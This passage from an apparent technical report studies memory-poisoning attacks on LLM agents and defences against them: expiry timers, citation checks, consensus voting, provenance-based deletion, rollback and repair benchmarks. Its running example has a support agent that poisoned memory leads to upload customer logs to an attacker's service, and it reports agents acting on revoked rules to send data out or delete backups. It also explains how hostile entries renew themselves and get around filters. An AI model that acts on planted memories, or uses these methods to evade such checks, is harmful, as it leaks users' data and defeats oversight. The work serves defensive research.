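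*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* proposed part of such a test. Its software was meant to lower the trust scores of stored entries as they aged and ignore entries that fell below a threshold. The researchers predicted that the attack would succeed less often over later harmless queries as older poisoned entries lost trust, and called this self-healing.

The researchers reported no results over time, so the prediction remains untested. The first run left no entries to age, and in the second run every stored entry still had the top score when they tried the filter. The half-life and how often the agent used the poisoned entries would determine whether decay removed them soon enough to prevent harm.

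Springdrift's trial was also too short to show much about decay. Brady reports on one agent working with one person for 23 days, which is shorter than the 30-day half-life. A fact learned on the first day would still have had 59% of its original confidence on the last day.

Popular memory tests don't fill this gap. According to tianpan.co, two of them, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, mainly reward an agent for recalling what somebody said in earlier conversations and hardly test whether it is still true. A system that never deletes anything can score well on them. Adding a timer could only lower its score on questions about expired entries, even if the timer would have stopped an attack.

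## How poisoned entries outlast a time limit

Even with a 28-day limit, the support agent's false note about the diagnostics service may last much longer than the calculations assumed. Using the note may restart its timer, or the agent may write the same claim again under a new date. A summary or procedure may still contain the claim after the note has expired. Some memory software also returns expired notes to the agent.

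### Timers that restart

Many timers count from an entry's last use. LangChain makes popular software for building agents, and its *How to add TTLs to your application* describes a time limit developers can set for stored entries. By default, every search that returns an entry restarts its timer. This keeps the entries an agent still needs, but a poisoned entry does harm only when the agent uses it, so the poisoned entries that do the most damage also last longest.

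Suppose again that relevant tasks arrive at random at an average rate of r per day, and that each one restarts a timer of L days. The entry expires only if L days pass without a relevant task. After any given use, the chance of this is e^(−rL). With an average of one task every two days and a 28-day timer, that chance is e^(−14), or less than one in a million.

Let T be the entry's average lifetime. Until the next task or the end of the timer, whichever comes first, an average of (1 − e^(−rL))/r days pass. With probability 1 − e^(−rL) the task comes first and the entry starts afresh, so

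T = (1 − e^(−rL))/r + (1 − e^(−rL)) × T

which gives

T = (e^(rL) − 1)/r

The table uses a 28-day timer and a 50% chance of harm per relevant task, and again assumes that nobody discovers the problem.

| Relevant tasks arrive about | Average lifetime if use restarts the timer | Expected harms if use restarts the timer | Expected harms if nothing restarts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 days | 6,600 years | No practical limit | 7 |
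| Every week | 375 days | 27 | 2 |
| Every 2 weeks | 89 days | 3.2 | 1 |
| Every 4 weeks | 48 days | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Every 3 months | 33 days | 0.18 | 0.16 |

A timer that restarts on use removes notes about rare faults almost on schedule and hardly ever removes notes about common ones.

Even unrelated tasks can restart an entry's timer, because a search may return the entry even if the agent then ignores it. A support agent with 20 unrelated tickets a day would renew the false note about once a day if 5% of those tickets retrieved it. That rate is near the low end of what Pulipaka and colleagues found for unrelated subjects.

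A stricter rule restarts the timer only when something other than the memory confirms the entry. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) takes a similar approach, counting an entry's staleness from its last verification and treating a retrieved memory as a hypothesis until the agent has checked it again. Copilot's 28-day timer also depends on a check, but the strength of that check varies. According to GitHub, Copilot compares a fact about a repository with the code that the fact cites, but relies on its own judgement to decide whether a user's preference still applies. A false preference could therefore be much easier to renew than a false fact about code.

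If a check wrongly confirms a false entry with probability q, the entry is renewed at a rate of rq instead of r. With q at 10% and a relevant task every two days, the average lifetime falls from 6,600 years to 61 days. But this assumes the mistakes are independent. If the support agent checks its note by opening the attacker's page again, the check will confirm the note every time, and requiring confirmation is no better than renewal on use.

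For this reason, a timer also needs a maximum age, after which the entry lapses however often the agent has used or confirmed it. The next table compares the rules for a 28-day timer, assuming a relevant task every two days and a 50% chance of harm each time the agent uses the false entry. In the third row, the agent uses the entry only when the check passes, as Copilot does with facts about code.

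| What restarts the timer | Average lifetime | Expected harms in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 days | 7 |
| Every use | 6,600 years | 91 |
| A check that is wrong 10% of the time, independently | 61 days | 1.5 |
| Every use, up to a maximum age of 90 days | 90 days | 22.5 |

The check prevents most of the harm by blocking nine uses in ten, even though renewal makes the entry last longer. A maximum age of 90 days allows far more harm, but it still works even if the check keeps making the same mistake.

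Relearning also takes little work for the notes that need it most. An agent that relearns a common fix every 90 days does so on about one in 46 relevant tickets. Notes about rare faults would take more work to relearn, but most of those expire through disuse anyway.

LangChain lets developers delete old conversation threads after a fixed time, which runs from when the limit took effect and isn't extended by activity. Memories, which can affect every later conversation, have a timer that by default restarts whenever an entry is read or written. A developer can stop reads from restarting the timer, but writes still restart it.

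### Claims that are written again

A maximum age works only if the software keeps the date a claim first entered memory, even when the entry is updated. In Google's Memory Bank, updating a memory can set its expiry to the current time plus the limit, according to Google Cloud. If a new ticket leads Memory Bank to reword the note about the diagnostics service, the time limit starts over for the false claim.

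An attacker can also design an entry that the agent saves repeatedly. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested hostile text that led web agents back to the page it came from. On each visit, the agent read the text again and could save it again. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash.

One version of the agent had a sliding-window memory, which keeps the most recent text and drops the oldest as new text arrives. This is a kind of time limit, measured in text instead of days. The agents first did three tasks that exposed them to the hostile page, then about 20 unrelated ones. Ordinary prompt injections dropped out once newer text had filled the window, but the text that led the agent back to its source remained throughout.

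Another version searched a store of 3,000 entries. After 300 tasks that exposed the agent to the page, the store held about 240 copies of the hostile text, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. A timer would have removed the oldest copies first and left the newer ones.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the memory processed the text. It succeeded in about 77% of later tasks when the agent kept its raw history, about 12% when it stored written reflections on its work, and 3% to 15% when it stored refined lessons. Yang, He and colleagues say that this reduction is not a valid defence, since a harmful action can still become a permanent rule. Their warning is fair, because even at 12% the agent would carry out the attack two or three times in 20 tasks. Still, summarising prevented most of the harm, perhaps because the hostile text was a long, explicit command, which a summarising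 model may discard as noise. A short false fact would probably survive more often.

This renewal continues only while the agent can reach the page. If the company blocked the address, a sliding window should eventually push the text out. A page that the agent finds again in a web search raises the same problem without any special design. To stop such a claim from getting a new term each time, the software would have to keep a record of when and where it first found the claim, even after the entry has expired.

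New entries can also come from the memory system's own records of what the agent did, without another visit to the page. In MemoryDojo, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues separated entries written in the original session from those the system wrote or altered later. For the refined hostile texts, the table shows which kind of entry appeared when a later task retrieved hostile material.

| Memory system | Original entries only | Later entries only | Both |
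|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 37% | 13% | 50% |
| Graphiti | 63% | 18% | 20% |
| Letta | 46% | 1% | 53% |
| Mem0 | 54% | 4% | 42% |
| Memora | 48% | 12% | 40% |

If a timer had removed only the original entries just before these retrievals, 37% to 63% of the retrievals would still have returned hostile material. A timer that expired earlier would do better, because the agent would have had less time to create new entries from the old ones.

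Later entries can also make the claim look more convincing. MemoryDojo suggests that several entries with the same instruction can make it seem like an established requirement or precedent. The support agent might then have one note that calls the diagnostics service approved and five records of successful uploads to it, all six based on the same false page.

### Copies in summaries and procedures

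The claim may have spread to other entries long before its first entry expires. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant her new door code. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate fact containing the code. A week later it uses the summary to write a profile of her. Deleting Alice's message leaves the code in the summary, the fact and the profile.

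Ameur and colleagues planted 71 invented secrets in ten long conversations and had a model with 7 billion parameters write the memories. The model copied 60 of the secrets exactly into its summaries and facts, where they stayed readable after the original messages were gone. The study was about privacy, but a false claim about a diagnostics service could spread through summaries in the same way.

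The remedy is to pass the expiry date on in the same way as authority. With d for the expiry date of an entry m that the agent made from the inputs x₁ to xₙ,

d(m) = min{d(x₁), …, d(xₙ)}

A procedure that combines the company handbook with the false note would expire when the note does. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to edited rules, cached plans and skills, and would extend recovery from the original record to everything derived from it.

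As with authority, it is hard to decide what counts as an input. Ameur and colleagues count everything in the model's context window when it wrote the entry. They proved that under this rule, a source can influence only the entries recorded as its descendants, provided the sources are independent. If Alice mentions her code in another message, that message needs deleting too.

The system, Linera, enforces the rule with encryption. The key to each entry depends on the keys to all its inputs, so destroying the key to one message makes every descendant unreadable, and the software doesn't have to find them first. An attacker who later stole all the files and the current keys could recover none of the 71 secrets. Under a less demanding rule, which counted only the three most similar texts as inputs, the attacker could still learn the subject of 13 of them.

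The strict rule also removes a great deal of harmless memory. If a memory has f original messages behind it, directly or through earlier summaries, and somebody deletes a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with probability

(1 − p)^f

When the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, f averaged 181.5, and deleting 1% of the messages removed 73.0% of the memories it had written. When it instead extracted facts from four messages at a time and read no earlier memories, f averaged 3.8, and the same deletion removed 3.8%.

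In the version with whole sessions, the agent's question-answering score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the 1% deletion. This counts only questions whose evidence had survived. The score returned to 27.9 after the model rewrote the lost memories from the remaining messages.

With timers, the same rule shortens the life of every summary. Suppose a summary draws on f notes whose ages are spread evenly between 0 and L days. On average, the note closest to expiry has

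L / (f + 1)

days left. With a 28-day limit, a summary of three notes would last about seven days and a summary of 13 about two. A practical system would therefore need to write from a few notes at a time, or rewrite a summary from the remaining notes whenever one of them expires.

Most memory systems do neither. Ding and colleagues found that forgetting is among the least implemented parts of agent memory, and that existing methods usually change one representation of a record while its copies survive. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a claim in a user's profile may stay active after the conversation behind it is gone, and treats how reliably deletions are passed on as an open question. Ordinary tests may miss this failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can complete a task successfully while a deleted fact still shapes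 its answer, so developers have to test for the deleted fact separately.

Procedures are a particularly difficult kind of copy because some agents, such as Hermes, keep revising them and build each new version around the steps that ran without an error. Dash and colleagues warn that later steps may then depend on a harmful step.

Suppose the support agent's procedure for sync failures uploads logs to the false diagnostics service. After a few tickets, the agent adds a step that reads the service's report and another that uses the report to choose a fix. These revisions give the procedure a recent date. If a timer or an employee then removes the upload, the two added steps stop working, which makes the upload look necessary.

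Dash and colleagues infer this growth from the design of Hermes. MPBench checks one follow-up session after a procedure is stored, so it doesn't show how often a harmful step becomes more established over many revisions. The inference is still a good reason not to treat an error-free run as confirmation. A safer design would give each step its own date and source, and a revision would not update the date of any step it kept.

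### Expired entries that still reach the agent

Even a correct expiry date has no effect until a program acts on it. LangChain's hosted service looks for expired entries every five minutes by default, but its underlying library doesn't run regular clean-ups unless a developer sets an interval, and LangChain promises deletion only on a best-effort basis. A new default limit also applies only to entries created after the developer deploys it, so a company that adds a limit because it suspects poisoning would have to delete the older entries by hand.

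Asking an agent to forget something may not delete it either. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the agent responds by downvoting a memory stored in the cloud. The user has to open the settings on GitHub to delete it permanently.

Checking an entry's date at every read is safer than relying on a clean-up program, because the entry stops working on time even if it is deleted late. Springdrift already calculates its decayed scores at every read. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether memory systems make a similar check when a newer rule replaces an old one.

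The researchers studied Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee in nine scenarios. In each, an old rule permitted something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, and a newer rule prohibited it. They asked an ordinary question about the subject, gave the search results to one of nine models and let it choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They repeated each combination of scenario and model ten times.

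The main test placed both rules directly in memory, with the old one marked as no longer valid. LangMem and Cognee deleted the old rule. Zep could not be tested because its programming interface doesn't accept a rule that is already revoked. Graphiti returned the old rule in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement, and the models took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials.

In Mem0, an invalid rule was marked with an expiry date in the past, so this part of the study also directly tests a time limit. With the default settings, Mem0 withheld every expired rule and the models took no unsafe actions. When the researchers changed one setting so that searches included expired entries, Mem0 ranked the old rule first in every scenario and the models took the unsafe action in 42.1% of trials. The abstract's claim that no system enforces revocation by default does not account for Mem0's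 result with the default settings.

The old rules probably ranked higher because similarity search favoured their wording, which tended to be more absolute than that of their replacements. The models received only the text of the two rules, with no dates or marks to show which was current. Their rates of unsafe action ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no clear link to model capability.

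Four of the scenarios had no safety rule in the prompt, and the models took the unsafe action in 81.0% of those trials. In the other five, the prompt prohibited the action and the rate was 12.9%, with most failures in a scenario about deleting backups. The two groups involved different actions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the prohibition alone.

Shen and colleagues then tried several defences on Graphiti and on Mem0 with expired entries included.

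| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Prompt telling the model to disregard replaced facts | 37.2% |
| Check on the chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter that withholds marked entries from the search results | 0.0% |

The prompt helped little because the model couldn't identify which fact to disregard. The check on the action worked better, although the researchers gave it the text of the revoked rules, which a real check might not have. The filter worked completely because it kept the old rule out of the model's input.

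A filter can act only on a mark that exists and is readable. When the researchers supplied the change as ordinary text and left the software to notice it, Graphiti marked the old rule in four of nine scenarios, Zep did so in six, and the other three systems never did. Zep also hid its marks from the programs that use it. Timers avoid the problem of missing marks because the software doesn't have to recognise a contradiction.

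For systems without usable marks, Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the agent and the memory. It first withholds anything the memory has marked as revoked or whose expiry date has passed. Then, if two facts about the same subject conflict, for example because one contains a negation or a different number, it withholds the older one. If it can't determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version relied on the order of the search results in such cases. On a memory system that gave no dates, it withheld the current rule and kept the old one, which raised unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

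Wherever marks were available, the guard matched the filter, as expected, because both read the same marks. When the software had to detect the change itself, the guard eliminated unsafe actions on Mem0 but only reduced them from 364 to 315 in 810 trials on Zep. On Graphiti and Cognee, the guard slightly increased unsafe actions because it sometimes withheld facts that were still valid.

The guard's preference for newer facts is also risky when an attacker can poison the memory. Shen and colleagues designed the guard for honest updates, in which the newer rule is the right one. If an attacker plants a false claim that contradicts an older, correct note, the guard could withhold the correct note. A company worried about poisoning could use the first stage, which enforces dates and marks, and apply the second only when the newer fact comes from a source with enough authority to replace the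 older one.

The filter also has to cover every agent that reads the memory. In a test on Graphiti, one agent carried out a task, a second, the reviewer, answered a separate question about what the policy required, and a third planned the next request. When the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer did too in 96.3% of cases, because its own search returned the same old rule. It provided almost no independent check. Filtering all three agents' searches reduced unsafe actions to zero.

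In a further test, agents had tools, including simulated ones for running commands and sending data. They used a dangerous tool in 17.2% of runs without a defence and 2.2% with the filter. A guard that blocked dangerous commands left the rate at 17.2%, because the old rule also led to actions that the guard did not classify as dangerous.

The filter stopped working once an agent had recorded its own decision. Shen and colleagues let an agent act on an old rule and saved a note of its decision. They then gave related tasks to new agents whose searches left out the old rule. When the researchers wrote the note directly into memory, the new agents took the unsafe action in 71.6% of cases in the first later session and 83.1% in the third. Graphiti's normal processing kept few such notes as current entries, which lowered the rates to 7.5% and 12.8%. In both versions, the old rule was marked as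 revoked but the note was not. If the note had inherited the rule's status, the filter would have withheld it.

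## Checking stored beliefs again and repairing memory

An expiry timer can stop the support agent from using its false note without anyone learning that the note was false, and the agent may write it again a week later. Finding the mistake requires comparing the note with other evidence, which can be done when the agent is about to use the note, at regular intervals, or after something has gone wrong.

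| Timing | Comparison | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| At the moment of use | The entry against its original source, an independent record or related entries | The agent or a guard program |
| On a schedule | Many entries against each other or against newer records | A maintenance program, often with a language model, or a person |
| After an incident | What the agent did against what it does when an entry is missing | An investigator, often with a program that reruns the task |

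Review at the moment of use spends effort only on entries that are about to matter, but it adds work to every task. Scheduled review also covers entries that nobody has used lately, but it leaves a false entry active until the next round. If reviews happen every D days and each has a chance c of catching the entry, independently of earlier ones, the entry stays active for an average of

D × (1/c − 1/2)

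days. With weekly reviews that catch half of all false entries, that is 10.5 days. For a note that comes up every two days and causes harm half the time, it means between two and three harmful actions. Review after an incident has the clearest evidence to work with, but it comes too late for the first victim and never happens if nobody notices the harm.

Some systems keep reviewing a record for as long as it is stored. *MemGuard* (2026) describes one that stores a verifier's verdict with each record of past work, along with how often the agent has used the record and which other records it conflicts with. The system later uses these details to merge, summarise or archive records. MemGuard beat the strongest earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. The benchmarks measure ordinary programming and web tasks, so these gains are evidence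 that maintaining memory improves performance, but not that it helps an agent resist an attacker.

### How Copilot checks a fact

GitHub designed Copilot Memory so that agents check stored facts when they use them. It had considered a background service that would remove duplicates, settle conflicts and delete stale facts. It chose the simpler approach because the service would be complex and expensive to run, and agents would still have to reconcile facts with the code when they read them.

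In GitHub's example, Copilot reviews a pull request (a proposed code change) in which an experienced developer has updated a version number in three files at once. Copilot stores the fact that the three numbers must match, along with a reason and a citation to the exact line in each file. When a later session starts, the software loads the repository's most recent facts into the prompt. Before applying the fact about version numbers, the agent opens the cited lines in the current branch, the version of the code it is working on.

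If the cited lines support the fact and the fact is useful, the agent uses it and stores it again with a new date. If the code contradicts the fact, or a cited line doesn't exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot uses only validated facts, so a fact that fails the check should have no effect and will disappear after 28 days without use. The check also covers facts from pull requests that developers closed without merging, which may describe code that never became part of the project.

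An agent needs to know the project to discover that three numbers belong together, but it can check them with three short reads. GitHub saw no significant delay in its tests, while the model-based filter on retrieved memories that Bhowmik tested used 3% more tokens. However, GitHub says the prompt tells the agent to verify each fact, so the check depends on the model following that instruction.

Copilot can store facts about a repository only in response to actions by users with write access, so a stranger can't start a session on somebody else's project and have it store a false rule. But the restriction doesn't cover everything the agent reads while working. If a maintainer asked Copilot to review a stranger's pull request, Copilot could store a false fact from the stranger's text, and the citation check would have to catch it. Repository owners can also review stored facts and delete them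 by hand.

To test the check, GitHub planted facts that contradicted the code. In every case, the agents checked the citations, found the contradiction and corrected the fact. GitHub does not say how many cases there were. The planted facts also cited irrelevant or nonexistent places in the code, which made them easier to catch than a careful attacker's would be.

GitHub's test does not cover a harmful fact that the cited code supports. Suppose an old test file contains a password in plain text, and an attacker gets Copilot to store the fact that this project keeps passwords in its source files. The cited line exists and agrees with the fact, so the agent could accept the fact and then put passwords in new code.

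Even without an attack, an agent can store a belief that its citations don't fully support. Three identical version numbers show that the numbers match today, but the rule that they must match is the agent's interpretation. An attacker could also cite accurate lines to support a rule that nobody on the project made.

GitHub also ran A/B tests comparing users with and without memory. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests with memory and 83% without. For code review, positive feedback on comments was 77% with memory and 75% without. Memory is therefore still useful when agents check it first. No group used unchecked memory, so the tests do not show how much the check contributed.

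### Comparing a memory with other memories

Many beliefs, such as a user's preferences, can't be checked against code. The support agent's note has only one source, the attacker's page, which would confirm it.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, compare a memory with other memories instead. For example, a note that urgent-looking emails come first sounds sensible by itself, but it would lead an agent to favour a phishing message. A-MemGuard retrieves several related memories, four by default, and has the model reason from each one separately to a course of action. It reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of things and relations, ρ, and measures how far that chain differs from the rest. A memory stays in use only if

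d(ρᵢ, {ρ₁, …, ρ_K}) ≤ τ

where K is the number of memories, d is the difference score and τ is the highest difference allowed. The system saves rejected chains in a separate store of "lessons". If the agent's next plan resembles one of them, the agent has to revise the plan.

According to the paper's abstract, A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%. That matches the results for the retrieval stage of AgentPoison attacks on a health-record agent, where success fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The share of attacks that changed the final result fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the set-up. On general-knowledge questions, this share fell less, from 28–54% to 18–43%. Against MINJA, it fell from about two thirds to about one quarter. The change in accuracy on harmless health-record tasks ranged from 1.3 points up to 11.7 points down.

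Retrieving more memories lowered the final attack rate, in one set-up from 42% with two memories to 4% with eight. In other experiments, however, retrieving more memories increased exposure to poison, so a designer who relies on this comparison has to accept that exposure in return for a better vote.

Voting also requires most of the memory to be benign, which Wei and colleagues assume. The support agent's false note and five records of uploads based on it would be six entries that agree. If an employee then adds a correct note that the service is not approved, that note is the outlier, and the system could discard it and save the reasoning based on it as a mistake to avoid. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few entries, but fails when the store has so many consistent false entries that they become the consensus.

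The comparison also fails when there is only one record, because there is nothing to compare it with. This would often happen with a note about a new error code. When Pan and colleagues adapted A-MemGuard for their experiments, they had it skip the check in such cases instead of counting the record as safe.

The result also depends on the model that does the reasoning. According to *SAFE-Mem* (2026), A-MemGuard removed half of the successful attacks on GPT-5.6-terra but under a fifth of those on GPT-4o-mini. The weaker model needed protection more, since 49.8% of attacks on it succeeded without a defence, compared with 26.7% on the stronger one.

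### Contradictions, second sources and people

A simpler program can look for pairs of entries that contradict each other. This works poorly when a new false claim contradicts nothing in the store. A contradiction shows that at least one of the two entries is wrong, but not which one. In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried deleting the entries that most contradicted their neighbours after MINJA attacks. With GPT-4o, attack success on questions fell only from 70% to 58%. With two other models it rose, possibly because this method had deleted correct entries.

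How entries arrived can reveal coordination that their text does not. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look for entries that share a writer, a context or a short burst of time. When language models judged entries one by one, Llama-3.1-70B caught 31% of the poisoned ones and Mistral-7B caught none. The check on writers and timing caught at least 93% in both cases, but it is designed for coordinated attacks. The support agent's six entries would accumulate gradually over ordinary tickets, all written by the same agent, so they might look like normal work.

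A second source, as in Louck's design, helps only if it is independent of the first. If c is the chance that both sources rest on the same false original, for example because one web page copied another, and q is the chance that either one is wrong independently, the chance that both confirm a false claim is

c + (1 − c) × q²

If each source has a 10% chance of being wrong, two independent sources would both be wrong 1% of the time. A 5% chance that a common origin makes both wrong raises this to about 6%, so a company gains more from choosing unrelated sources than from adding more of the same kind. Lin and colleagues describe work by Karunanidhi in which penalizing untrusted sources more heavily could recover accuracy after plain false claims had evaded a content filter, but could also exclude true evidence.

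Human reviewers can consult company records, but they often see only the stored sentence. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that without its provenance, that sentence looks like any honest summary. A support worker might accept the note about the diagnostics service, but object on seeing that the agent got the claim from an unknown website while handling a customer's ticket and has since sent five customers' logs there. Anthropic's experiment with command approvals showed that reviewers also tire, so a company could ask them to review only entries that name a payment account or a destination for data.

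### Beliefs that depend on reasons

A reviewer who correctly rejects the note has dealt with only one entry, and the agent's procedure for sync failures and its records of past uploads may depend on that entry. Artificial intelligence researchers worked on a general form of this problem long before language models. Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system, a type later known as a reason maintenance system, recorded which conclusions a program had computed from which others. When a conclusion changed, the system used these records to trace which others were affected.

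The basic rule is that a program accepts a conclusion only while it has at least one recorded reason whose premises it also accepts. In the support example, the attacker's page is the only reason for the note, and the note is the only reason for the upload step in the procedure. Once an employee rejects the page, the note loses its support, and so does the upload step. If the company handbook independently recommends restarting the sync program, that step stays, even if the page recommended it too.

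Entries in memory can support each other in a circle. For example, the agent may treat its successful uploads as evidence that the service is approved, although it made those uploads only because of the note. If the note and the uploads can each count as a reason for the other, both survive after the page is gone. A repair program must therefore trace every belief back to something outside the circle.

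This approach takes one side in an old disagreement about rational belief. On the foundations view, an agent should hold a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. On the coherence view, a belief's origin doesn't matter as long as the belief fits with the agent's others. Copilot's citation check is close to the foundations view, and A-MemGuard is close to the coherence view. The foundations view suits a memory that someone may have poisoned, because an attacker can easily write false entries that fit together. However, it requires a record of reasons, which most agent memories don't keep.

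### Finding the bad entry

Suppose a customer discovers that private logs reached an outside server. The company first has to find which entry caused the upload. MemAudit does this by rerunning the task without each retrieved memory in turn:

influence of m = harm with every memory − harm with m removed

If the agent stops uploading the logs when the note is missing, the note gets a high score. Tan and colleagues add a second score for how much an entry conflicts with similar ones, then delete the entries with the highest totals. They tested this against MINJA attacks on three models, with 15% or 20% of the memory poisoned. Attacks succeeded 50% to 83% of the time before the clean-up. Afterwards, they succeeded 10% of the time in one case and never in the other five. With the rerun score alone, attacks still succeeded 28% to 48% of the time.

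The method often failed when poisoned entries made up a larger share of the memory. After the clean-up, attacks on the question-answering agent still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time when 25% of the memory was poisoned, and 90% to 100% of the time when half was. This may be because the formula misses false entries that have the same effect. If either of two false entries is enough to cause the upload, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero. The two also agree with each other, which makes them look less unusual. Tan and colleagues suggest rolling back the memory or cleaning all of it in such cases.

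The tests made the search easier than it would be in a real investigation. The program had a precise criterion for harm, such as whether the agent had bought the attacker's chosen product, and it could rerun tasks freely. A company also needs a log of which memories the agent retrieved, or a way to reconstruct that retrieval.

### Removing what came from it

Deleting only the first bad entry can achieve very little. Lin and colleagues describe a study by Shang and colleagues in which an agent learned new skills from the results of earlier ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while also removing every later skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

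*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) withdraws a bad entry and everything derived from it before building any replacements, and uses the replacements only after validating them. *MemTX* (2026) revokes derived beliefs, but takes derived summaries out of use only until it can rebuild them from the remaining sources. It also tries to compensate for reversible actions and logs the others. For example, if a support agent wrongly believed that a customer was due a refund, the system can withdraw the belief and the customer profile based on it, but if the refund has already gone out, it can only log it. It also can't repair anything whose origin nobody recorded.

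*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of a failed task a repair program has to redo. The program follows recorded dependencies from the faulty memory, keeps any step that has independent support, and reruns only the affected steps that lead to the final answer. The 150 test cases involved shopping, travel and customer support, and the program was told at the start which memories were faulty. These included poisoned entries, out-of-date entries, entries about the wrong user, and faulty summaries.

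The table's second column shows how often the failure returned when the agent received the last request again with the repaired memory. The third combines the first two to show the share of all cases in which the answer was right both times.

| Repair method | Right after repair | Failure returned | Right both times | Good memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
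| Delete every retrieved memory | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Language model decides what to redo | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Redo affected steps only | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Redo most steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

Wang, Yu and colleagues emphasise that their targeted method had the best immediate result and used fewer model calls than the language model needed. For a company that has just had a leak, how well the repair lasts (third column) matters more, and the targeted method ranks third on that measure. Redoing most of the task gave the most lasting repair but took about four times as many calls. Out-of-date memories caused much of the problem, and 78.1% of those failures returned after a targeted repair.

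The experiment provides little evidence about tracing long chains of poisoned notes. Of the 143 derived memories the program checked, 141 had independent support, and it took none of the 143 out of use. Its support check was also lenient, since one unaffected source could keep a whole plan in use even if that source supported only part of it.

### Rolling back the whole memory

If nobody recorded how entries depend on each other, the company can restore a complete copy of the memory from before the bad write. This removes the bad entry and everything derived from it without anyone having to trace those entries, but it also removes everything useful that the agent learned afterwards. If the bad entry went unnoticed for six weeks, restoring the copy would erase six weeks of learning.

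An old copy can also bring back information that somebody has since asked the company to delete. Lin and colleagues write the correct result of a rollback from time t to an earlier time t₀ as

restored memory = Pₜ(memory at t₀)

where Pₜ applies the deletion and access rules in force now. If a customer withdrew permission to keep some data on Tuesday, restoring Monday's copy must leave that data out. The same applies to any other poisoned entry that the company has already found and deleted.

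Rolling back the agent's memory cannot retrieve logs that have left the company. The company would still have to tell the affected customers and replace any passwords or keys in the logs.

### How often repair works

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured in *MemSecBench* whether agents could repair their own memory. In one example, a supplier's document gives a payment procedure valid until 30 June. The agent stores the payment details without the end date, so it would send a July payment to an obsolete account. A successful repair removes the old rule and keeps the correct preferences about that supplier.

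The benchmark has 310 cases, run on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. After each successful poisoning, the agent received the same general repair request, which did not identify the harmful entry. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86.3% of poisoned cases and kept every required good memory in 62.5%. They did both in only 56.1%. A test that counted only deletions would have greatly overstated the success of repair, because many agents also deleted good memories.

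Repair success rates ranged from 21% to 93%, and both extremes used the memory system A-MEM. With GPT-5.5 as the model, OpenClaw repaired 93% of its poisoned A-MEM cases and Hermes 24%. The software around the memory system can evidently affect repair as much as it affects the original write. Resistance to attack was also a poor predictor of repair. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replacing OpenClaw's own memory with A-MEM only lowered the share of attacks that succeeded from 59.0% to 56.5%, but raised successful repair from 46.3% to 87.6%. Each combination ran each case only once, so small differences mean little.

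A company can sometimes avoid repairing an agent's memory by having the agent reread the original record each time. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared the two approaches on hospital records, using two 7-billion-parameter models. The records changed because the hospital system withdrew a document as misfiled or replaced it with a new version, not because of an attacker.

In 288 uses after a document was withdrawn, no method listed a drug whose only source was that document. This was expected, because every method removed the document or the notes derived from it before the next use.

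Replacements were harder. Chu doubled the strength of one medicine in the records of 13 patients. Agents that read the current records gave the new strength for all 13 with both models. Agents that rebuilt or repaired their memory did so for eight or nine. In every miss, the model received the new value but left it out of its answer, so a correct store doesn't guarantee correct behaviour.

When the models read the records again, they left out other medicines more often. If success means listing the new strength and every other medicine, re-reading succeeded for 9 and 10 patients and targeted memory repair for 8 and 7. This difference is too small to be statistically significant, and none of the four main tests in a follow-up study reached significance either.

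Token use differed more clearly. Targeted repair used a tenth to a fifth as many tokens as a full rebuild. But when Chu included the tokens for creating and using the memory, targeted repair used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many as re-reading in the main test on short records. With records of about 10,000 tokens, after 2 to 14 uses memory had used fewer tokens in total than re-reading everything each time, partly because the model had failed to extract all of the text. Reading only the relevant documents used the fewest tokens at every length. This favours having the support agent look up a short list of approved services before each upload rather than remember it. The agent could still use memory for fixes that took a long search to find.

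### Testing the repaired agent

A test after repair has to use tasks related to the false belief, because a poisoned agent behaves almost normally on other tasks. One clean run is weak evidence that the repair worked. If an entry affects 56% of related sessions, as the laboratory rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 imply, an entry that is still there has less than a 2% chance of going unnoticed in five runs. If it affects only 6%, as on OpenClaw, the tester needs 49 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. Both calculations assume that the runs are independent.

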